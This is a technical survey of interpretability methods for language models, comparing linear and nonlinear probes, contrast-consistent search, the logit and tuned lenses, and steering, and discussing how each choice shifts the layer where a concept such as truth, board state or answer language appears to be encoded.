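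In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the disc labels from black and white to "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it was) and "theirs" (belonging to the opponent). The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong. The black/white results are from Li and colleagues, and the mine/theirs results are from Nanda and colleagues.

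| Layer | Black/white, linear | Black/white, nonlinear | Mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The mine/theirs results were originally labelled layers 0 to 7, probably by mistake. Nanda and colleagues could detect whether a square was empty with only 76.8% accuracy at layer 0, so a probe that also has to distinguish whose disc is on the square could hardly have reached 90.9% there. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, ran the same kind of probe on their own copy of the network and got error rates within 0.1 percentage points of the mine/theirs ones at layers 1 to 8. With black/white labels, their linear probe was wrong 24% to 25% of the time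 at every layer.

Colour is hard for a linear probe because it is an XOR of ownership and turn, the same function that the linear probe could not decode in the toy network. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. The size of the error fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong 23.5% of the time.

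Ownership is also more useful than colour for predicting a legal move, since the rules are the same for both colours. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the attention heads in layers 3 and 4 attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

If an error of at most 10% counts as decodable, the board first becomes decodable at layer 1 with mine/theirs labels. With black/white labels, the nonlinear probe first reaches that threshold at layer 2, and the linear probe doesn't reach it at any layer. The linear probe's accuracy on black/white labels still peaks at layer 3, which someone could easily report as the layer where the network represents the board.

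The choice between labels is rarely this clear in language models. Lee and colleagues point out that studies have used the label "gender" both for pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" and for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Probes for the two may peak at different layers.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided choosing a label. They trained seven models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and tested whether a linear map could align one model's representations with another's. The representations aligned closely, but they used only the final layer, so the result doesn't show which layer encodes a concept first.

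### Logistic regression and difference of means

Two linear probes with the same labels can still disagree if they have different training objectives. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. Difference of means needs no search. It takes the average activation for each class, μ₁ and μ₀, and sets

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score for an activation h is then w · h. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced this method for true and false statements as "mass-mean probing" and reported that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. A linear support vector machine, one of the methods in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), instead finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

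A made-up layer with two coordinates shows how choosing between difference of means and logistic regression can move the onset. Truth, t, is +1 or −1, and an unrelated feature, n, is +3 or −3, with all four combinations equally common. The first coordinate holds t + n and the second holds n. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so difference of means scores each example by t + n. That sum always has the same sign as n, so the probe is right half the time. Logistic regression can recover t by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so it is right every time.

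Suppose a later layer removes n from the first coordinate. Difference-of-means accuracy would jump to 100% at that layer, while logistic regression accuracy would have been 100% all along. The logistic regression curve therefore shows the earlier layer where truth is linearly readable, while the difference-of-means curve shows the later layer where truth accounts for most of the variation along its own direction.

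But subtracting the second coordinate may add noise in a new dataset if n no longer appears in that coordinate in the same way. This change cannot hurt difference of means, which does not use the second coordinate.

### Contrast-consistent search

Both methods need labels, which is a problem for learning what a model knows about questions people can't answer. A tuned lens avoids concept labels by training on the model's own final predictions, but those may be false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses neither labels nor the model's outputs.

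CCS starts from yes/no questions. It makes two versions of each question, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and saves the activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

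L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the other term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

The pair 0 and 1 also has a loss of 0, so the objective doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, random guesses would average about 52% under that rule.

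Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for bias towards one answer.

Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but the middle layers did better in two of their models, T5 and UnifiedQA. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of UnifiedQA's prompts, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's activations, which are close to the output, but went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the encoder's. A low CCS score may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, still uses the last available layer by default.

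Reports differ on how much the layer affects CCS accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varies significantly between layers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found little sensitivity to layer in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the variation may come from training, because the CCS loss, unlike that of logistic regression, has local optima. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained CCS at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, and CCS didn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. A drop in CCS accuracy at one layer may therefore be due to a failed training run, so each layer needs several random starts.

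### What CCS finds instead of truth

The more serious objection is that the loss is not specific to truth, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. Let h be any yes/no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions an animal. A probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. These outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, and a probe that only detects mentions of animals gets a perfect score.

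The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. So the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the CCS probes then separated the two words perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews' sentiment was at chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened at all the layers they tried in Chinchilla, so choosing a different layer would not have helped.

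Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was also harder to distract, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times.

The probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. The prompt gives her view and then ends in "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the two words match. Either way, they don't detect the sentiment of the review.

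CCS seems to find whatever feature stands out most in the contrast pairs. Contrastive representation clustering (CRC), a simpler method that ignores logical consistency, takes the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It scored 70.1% in the original experiments, nearly as well as CCS at 71.2%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations removes the most prominent difference in the pairs, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

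This makes a CCS layer curve hard to interpret. If truth stands out most at layer 15 and a person's opinion stands out most at layer 20, the probes at those layers are detecting different things. A fall in accuracy from layer 15 to layer 20 would show that truth has become less prominent, but a supervised probe might still detect it equally well.

### The correct answer or the model's answer

Supervised probes can also learn the wrong concept if two labels agree throughout the training data. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up such a case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

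The model answers correctly in Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. In Bob's prompts, the two can differ. Logistic regression probes from the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while some from later layers gave the model's wrong answer. Plotting probe accuracy by layer for Alice's prompts alone would not show this difference.

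Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest informative layer, meaning the first whose AUROC on the training distribution satisfies

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. Several training objectives were compared at the selected layer. In the hardest test, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The scores below are the share recovered of the gap between a probe that learned Bob's answers (0) and one that learned Alice's (1).

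| Objective | Token it reads | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Last of the prompt | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | Last of the prompt | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Answer | 0.75 |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | Answer | 0.72 |
| CCS | Answer | 0.54 |
| CRC | Answer | 0.54 |

Difference of means did relatively poorly on its own training distribution but transferred as well as logistic regression, which fits the invented example above. CCS and CRC rarely switched to the model's wrong answers in later layers, so they depend less on choosing the right layer, but their accuracy was lower to begin with. Training on all the examples, including Bob's, as someone without labels would want to do, reduced CCS to 0.15 and CRC to 0.36.

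These results are better evidence about which layers transfer than about where each objective peaks. They most clearly support choosing an early layer from the plateau for a supervised probe that has to work when the model's output is wrong.

### Which token the probe reads

Contrast pairs may have an advantage partly because the probe reads the answer token, whose activation can reflect a judgement about a specific answer. The last token of the prompt comes before any answer.

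A single attention step can add a lot of information to a token position. In the Othello network, a linear probe's accuracy at telling whether a square is empty rises from 76.8% at the latest move's embedding to 98.9% after the attention step in layer 1. Nanda and colleagues traced this increase to attention heads that copy earlier moves into later positions.

Most of the truth probes above read one token, usually the last. Another option is to average the activations over all n tokens. A third is to learn how much weight each token should get:

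αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the activation at token i, and the probe learns the vector q along with its other parameters. It applies a linear classifier to the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ. Because the weights αᵢ depend on the activations, the probe as a whole is not linear, even though its last step is.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and one word in the middle gives away the concept. At layer 10, attention copies the information to every later token. A last-token probe first detects the concept at layer 10. A probe that learns how to weight the tokens can pick out the word at layer 0, much as a keyword search would. Averaging the tokens at layer 0 leaves the signal at a hundredth of its strength. If the noise at each token is independent, averaging divides the noise by only 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio is a tenth of what it is at the word itself. The performance of a probe on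 the average may therefore start low and rise at layer 10, when about half the tokens carry the signal.

All three curves describe the same network, so the choice of token depends on the question. The last token is the natural choice for testing when the model has the concept available for its next prediction. Probing the relevant word and the last token separately, then comparing the two curves, is better for finding where the concept starts. The relevant word may be easy to find, since GridLoc usually gave the most weight to the same word at every layer of BERT.

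### Peak layers for hallucination

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) shows how the data can affect the result in more recent models. Aiersilan probed Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Each of the four datasets had 400 examples, about half of them true, and the probes read the last token of the answer.

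These are the peak layers for a multilayer probe, with those for a linear probe in brackets:

| Dataset | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Multilayer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 14 (13) | 16 (16) | 19 (19) | 0.908–0.925 |
| HaluEval-QA | 15 (15) | 18 (18) | 25 (19) | 0.998 |
| FEVER | 17 (17) | 15 (14) | 21 (20) | 0.927–0.959 |
| Synthetic facts | 28 (32) | 20 (18) | 18 (17) | 0.999–1.000 |

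On the synthetic data, the score is 1.000 at several layers in both Llama and Qwen, so the choice of a highest-scoring layer is arbitrary. The choice is nearly as arbitrary on HaluEval-QA, where Llama's curve is flat at about 0.998 from around layer 12 to layer 24, and Qwen's peak moves by six layers between probes whose best scores differ by 0.001.

Even on TruthfulQA, small differences between layers mean little. Each test set has only 80 examples, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Aiersilan estimates that always using layer 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen would lower AUROC by at most 0.02, which is more useful than the exact peaks.

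The benchmarks supplied the answers, so the probes learned to recognise a false answer in the input, which may differ from recognising that the model is making something up. The datasets also require different judgements. HaluEval-QA provides a passage that supports the right answer, while TruthfulQA pairs correct answers with plausible misconceptions. Some of the variation in peak layers may therefore come from giving different concepts the same label.

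Surface cues may also help separate the labels. On HaluEval-QA, the spread of attention in the first layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the supporting passage when the answer is right. Differences in answer length or wording could also produce this separation, and a bag-of-words baseline would help show whether they do.

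A more basic problem is that the synthetic data has 200 true examples but draws on only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so facts must repeat. Unless the split keeps all examples of a fact together, many facts will appear in both the training and test data, and the probe can memorise them.

### Checks for a badly chosen label

The simplest check uses pairs of examples that differ only in the concept, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin". The probe passes if it scores the true version higher. Topic and sentence structure can't help the probe, because they are the same in both versions. Both versions, and any other examples about the same fact, should go on the same side of the train-test split.

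Pairs like this still leave an alternative to truth, since "Paris" simply goes with "France" more often than "Berlin" does. Negation separates the two. "The capital of France is not Paris" has the same association but is false. For a probe trained only on statements without "not", the results at each layer suggest different readings:

| Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Likely reading |
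|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe tracks truth |
| High | Far below 50% | The probe tracks which words go together |
| High | About 50% | The probe relies on something that doesn't carry over |

If layer 8 matches the middle row and layer 14 matches the top row, the association first appears at layer 8, and layer 14 is a better candidate for where truth first appears. Adding negated statements to the training data also helps, but the probe might then learn to combine association and negation itself, so it is worth running the test without them first.

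The last check is to train the probe on one dataset and test it on another, at every layer. Testing only the peak layer would miss cases like the quirky models, where layers with similar scores generalised differently. The second dataset should include examples on which the intended label and its likely substitutes disagree. Mallen and colleagues did this by scoring some probes only on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe's scores match the truth and 0 means they match Bob's answers.

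Varying the prompt format can serve as a milder version of this test. In Mistral 7B, when a mixture of formats replaced a single one, CCS fell from 0.67 of the gap to −0.01, while logistic regression rose from 0.63 to 0.70.

The direction that counts as "true" has to stay fixed when the probe is tested on the second dataset. If a probe follows Bob and scores 0.1, choosing whichever direction scores higher would change the score to 0.9, and the layer would seem to pass.

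## Reading layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Most of the probes discussed so far need labels, and changing the labels can change the layer where a concept first appears. The logit lens requires no labels or training. It applies the model's own output layer to an activation from the middle of the network to get a next-token prediction. The layer where the right token first appears, which researchers often treat as the layer where the model arrives at its answer, depends on the choice of lens as much as ordinary probing results depend on the choice of probe. A better lens doesn't always identify this layer more reliably.

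### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method on GPT-2. A transformer normally predicts the next token from the last layer's vector alone. The logit lens does the same with an earlier vector:

1. Run the model on a text and save the vector h at one position after layer l.
2. Apply the model's final normalising step to h.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit.
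4. Turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the formula:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model's real output is LayerNorm(h + all later updates) W, and that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. No updates remain at the last layer, so there the lens gives the model's actual prediction.

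In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, while later layers gave words of roughly the right kind and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". The layer where the answer first appears also depends on the rule for reading the results, because the model's final choice was often among the top few tokens by the middle of the network, well before it ranked first.

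The post also explains that the lens would show nonsense if a model rotated its vectors at every layer, even though the model could still make exactly the same predictions. Residual connections and the usual penalty on large weights encourage layers to keep the same coordinates, but neither guarantees it.

### The tuned lens

A model whose hidden vector has two coordinates shows what the logit lens can miss. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions, and a is +1 if its answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". After layer 1 the vector is (0, a). Layer 2 copies the answer into the first coordinate, making the vector (a, a). The output layer uses only the first coordinate, x, without normalising the vector, and gives "yes" a logit of 2x and "no" a logit of −2x.

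After layer 2, the model gives its answer a probability of 98%. At layer 1, x is 0 for every question, so the logit lens gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. The answer is in the layer 1 vector, but on an axis that the output layer doesn't use.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first passes the vector through a learned affine map, which is a matrix A plus an offset b, with a separate map for each layer:

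TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates turns (0, a) into (a, 0), so the tuned lens assigns the right answer a 98% probability at layer 1. The answer first appears at layer 2 with the logit lens and at layer 1 with the tuned lens. A simpler lens that only rescaled and shifted each coordinate separately would fail at layer 1, because it would turn x = 0 into the same number for every question.

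Nobody supplies correct answers during training. The map learns to match the model's own final prediction p, by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and the lens's prediction q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v and is zero if the two predictions are identical. At layer 1 of the example, it is 0.87 bits for the logit lens and 0 for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues initialized each map to the identity, equivalent to a plain logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They argue that training on this target does not push the lens to learn more than the model has learned, a common worry about probes trained on correct labels. They also removed the directions that the tuned lens relied on most and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

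### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but not on several later models. On an example text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist found that even the first layers rarely resembled the input. The same lens can pick up the current word in one model and the next word in another, so we would learn little by comparing onset layers between the two.

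The logit lens's guesses can be biased towards certain tokens even when they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages at each layer with those at the output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages differed from the output's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had far less bias and predicted the next token better throughout.

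The likely cause is that the network's coordinates change with depth. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4. Even without these two, the correlations between coordinates change steadily from layer to layer. A map trained at one layer usually works at nearby layers with only a small loss, which grows as the correlations become less similar between layers. This fits Henry's finding that the direction of a concept can change a lot between layers.

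### What a tuned lens can guess

The tuned lens has the opposite problem. It can match the final output even at a layer that contains nothing to determine it. Suppose the vector at layer 0 of the toy model is (0, 0) for every question, so it contains nothing about the question. Suppose also that the model ends up answering "yes" to 80% of questions. The tuned lens will learn an offset of about 0.33 for the first coordinate, which gives "yes" a probability of 79% every time. Its top guess then matches the final answer on 80% of questions. With a threshold of 75% agreement, the answer would "appear" at layer 0.

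In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. They applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models predicted the next token in Wikipedia text. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at layer 1 but only about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in context.

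Gupta and colleagues also argue that easier words need fewer layers. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. But a lens that ranked "the" first for every text would also show it reaching the top rank at layer 1 whenever it was the final prediction. They got similar results using the last layer at which a word enters the top rank, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a blind guess that is right never changes. The share of early guesses that later change is more informative because it includes the wrong guesses.

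Several checks in the paper test whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens. In one, Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average probability at the output, and the two matched well. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate the probability of frequent words. But the blind lens in the toy model would pass the same check, since its constant 79% equals the average final probability of "yes".

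They also retrained a tuned lens for Pythia after cutting the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top guess in early layers, so its large share of the training loss probably isn't the only reason it appears there. But other frequent words kept their full weight, and a map that makes those words more likely might also make "the" more likely.

In the most convincing check, which doesn't depend on a lens, Gupta and colleagues replaced a model's activation while it was answering a multiple-choice question with one from a sentiment task. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but switched to "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. In three of the four models, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. In Llama3-8B it did not, partly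 because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, near the top. The check supports using the tuned lens to estimate when a model narrows down its options, but it doesn't test the claim about easier words.

With the logit lens, however, most of the top predictions in the same early layers are tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues think the logit lens can't decode these layers, and that rare tokens rank first because the vocabulary contains so many of them.

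The tuned lens can also show the layer after which the top answer stops changing. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used it this way on multiple-choice questions in five models. Wrong answers settled at about the same layers as right ones, or slightly later. Since the lens is trained to match the model's output whether or not that output is correct, an answer that settles early is weak evidence that the model encodes the truth.

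### Do multilingual models pass through English?

The choice of lens is central to a dispute about whether language models "think" in English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 prompts with one obvious next word. For example, one prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and stopped before the translation of "fleur" (flower). They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, then used the logit lens to track the probability of the Chinese and English versions across the layers.

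In the first half of the network, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, and the Chinese word became more probable in roughly the last five layers. The pattern was similar in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The answer therefore appears near the middle of the network if "first encoded" means the right meaning in any language, but close to the end if it means the right token.

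Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" what they were looking for. If a layer's vector decodes to "flower" and the model's output is the Chinese word for flower, the tuned lens lowers its loss by learning to map that vector to the Chinese word. The results could then miss an English stage even if it exists in the network. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a space that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages, but they don't claim that Llama-2 translates everything into English first.

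Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, go further and argue that models make key decisions in an English-centred space. They had four models generate sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it mostly did not appear for function words.

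Their other evidence comes from steering, in which they added a direction to the activations to change the topic of the output. When the output wasn't English, directions computed from English sentences still worked better than directions computed from sentences in the output language. This result doesn't depend on a lens, and it fits an English-centred space. But the models were also trained on far more English, so English sentences may simply give a cleaner estimate of the topic's direction.

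Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations. Besides the two lenses, they fitted a cluster to each language's activations at every layer and measured which cluster a new activation resembled. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the three methods gave different answers for the second half of the network:

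| Method | Language it favours | Why it might do so |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Much more English than the other two | English tokens are easy to reach through the output layer |
| Tuned lens | The language of the prompt | Its training target is the final output, usually in that language |
| Clusters | The language of the prompt | The clusters come from the language of the input text |

The clusters also showed languages mixing early in some models, whereas the lens readings mostly changed much later. The two methods rarely indicated the same main language at any point in the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't decide which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. Models also differed in how strongly English competed with the target language on translation prompts. The competition was strong in Llama-2, weaker in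 Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compared the logit lens with activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the lens probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23 and rose to 0.38 at layer 24. Patching mostly gave the same onset layers, so the English stage is probably not just an artefact of the lens.

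There is fairly good evidence that the middle layers of some models favour English words. That isn't enough to establish that these models think in English, but a tuned lens that shows no English stage can't refute that claim either.

### "Steerable but Not Decodable"

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three decoders on 12 tasks where, unlike in the language dispute, researchers know the right answer. The tasks included giving a country's capital, a word's plural and a word's first letter. Nadaf ran them on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which makes 72 combinations of task and model.

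For each combination, Nadaf computed a function vector, the average activation after 15 worked examples of the task minus the average without examples. Adding this vector at one layer should make the model do the task when the prompt contains no examples. Steering this way counted as successful if accuracy passed 10% at the best layer and strength. Nadaf applied the logit lens to activations from prompts without examples or steering, and counted it as successful if the correct token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases at the lens's best layer.

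Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but steering failed. The opposite was more common:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens works | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The logit lens failures might only mean that the answer was encoded along a direction the output layer doesn't use, so Nadaf tried a tuned lens. It succeeded in 1 of the 14 cases where steering works and the logit lens fails. Nadaf then trained a multilayer probe with 1,024 hidden units on the ten cases in the table above, and it succeeded in 5.

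These counts aren't directly comparable. The paper doesn't explain why one analysis has 14 cases and the other has 10. A task about reversing sentiment may account for part of the difference, since it appears among Gemma's gaps in the tuned-lens analysis but not in the table.

This tuned lens is also much simpler than the original. It can only rescale and shift each coordinate, so for Llama it has about 8,000 parameters per layer, where a full map would have almost 17 million. It is trained to match the final layer's activation by squared error, while the original is trained to match the final prediction by KL divergence. Its training data is about 8,000 examples from the tasks. Failure with such a restricted lens is weaker evidence that the answer isn't there, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because this lens would also miss the answer in the two-coordinate example. The 13 remaining gaps therefore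 don't show that a full tuned lens would fail.

These are the results for the ten cases. "Instruct" marks the instruction-tuned models, and the lens and probe columns give top-ten accuracy:

| Model and task | Steering | Logit lens | Probe | Probe, shuffled labels | Probe's best layer | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 2 of 32 | Yes |
| Llama base, category | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | 6 of 32 | Yes |
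| Llama instruct, first letter | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | 32 of 32 | Yes |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | 38 of 42 | Yes |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 32 of 32 | Yes |
| Llama base, first letter | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 28 of 32 | No |
| Llama base, colour | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | 4 of 32 | No |
| Gemma instruct, colour | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | 42 of 42 | No |
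| Mistral instruct, colour | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | 32 of 32 | No |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 12 of 32 | No |

The probe had to score at least 0.10 and beat the same probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 0.05, a version of selectivity. The colour task has only about eight possible answers, so almost any probe can get the right one into its top ten. The probe trained on shuffled labels scores 0.88 or more, so the comparison can't reveal a real signal. In three of the five remaining gaps, this test therefore couldn't have found the answer, so those gaps aren't evidence that no decoder can.

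Although the probe is nonlinear, it can still decode less accurately than the logit lens. On antonyms in the Llama base model, the lens has a top-ten accuracy of 0.62 and the probe only 0.08. The lens uses an output layer that already covers the whole vocabulary, while the probe must learn from fewer than 80 words per task and then handle new ones. The small dataset also makes it uncertain which layer is best. For capitals, layer 2 is the best of 16 layers tested on 18 countries, which is weak evidence that Llama encodes capitals that early.

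Some of the gaps may also come from how Nadaf scored the answers. Steering succeeded if the right answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, which was up to five tokens long for most tasks, but the lens was scored only on the next token. For capitals in the Llama base model, the logit lens peaked at 0.056 at layer 32, the last layer, where its output is just the model's own next-token prediction. Even after steering, it never rose above 0.078 at any layer, although 88% of the steered outputs contained the right capital. The capital may have come a token or two later, or Nadaf may have checked for the wrong form of the token. Either would create a gap even if no information were hidden from the lens. For the first-letter task, an output that repeated the word would count as a success because it contains the right letter.

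The paper claims that, for four example tasks shown in a figure, steering works best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens can read the answer only at layers 28 to 32. Across all cases with both a best steering layer and a layer where the logit lens can read the answer, the median gap between the two is 12 layers and the largest is 26.

The gap is still real for many tasks, but it isn't the same concept becoming readable later. Nadaf interprets the function vector as an instruction, such as "give the capital", that later layers carry out. When Nadaf decoded the function vectors with the logit lens, the top 50 tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, and on average no more than 3.5% of them were correct answers. The lens decodes the answer in late layers but mostly fails to decode the instruction.

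### Readers that describe activations in words

Lenses of this kind show only information that affects the output tokens. They can show that a model is about to write "Paris", but a concept like the depth of a parse tree has no token of its own, so it shows up only if it changes which word comes next. Training also makes the tuned lens discard anything that doesn't help predict the final output. Failing to find a concept with a lens is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing, especially for something like an intention that the model doesn't put into words.

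A newer group of methods uses a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts an activation into the model's processing of a different prompt, such as one asking for a description, and lets the model continue from there. Activation Oracles are models trained to take an activation as input and answer free-form questions about it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) jointly train a verbaliser model, which writes a description of the activation, and a reconstructor model, which tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

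These are the most expressive decoders in use, so the problem of powerful probes is most extreme here. Nikolaou and colleagues found that even a layer 1 vector can identify the whole prompt. A language model that recovered the prompt from that vector could infer the topic, the sentiment or whether the text is true, even if the original network had not yet done so. The first layer at which a concept appears in such a decoder's output may therefore depend more on the decoder than on the network.

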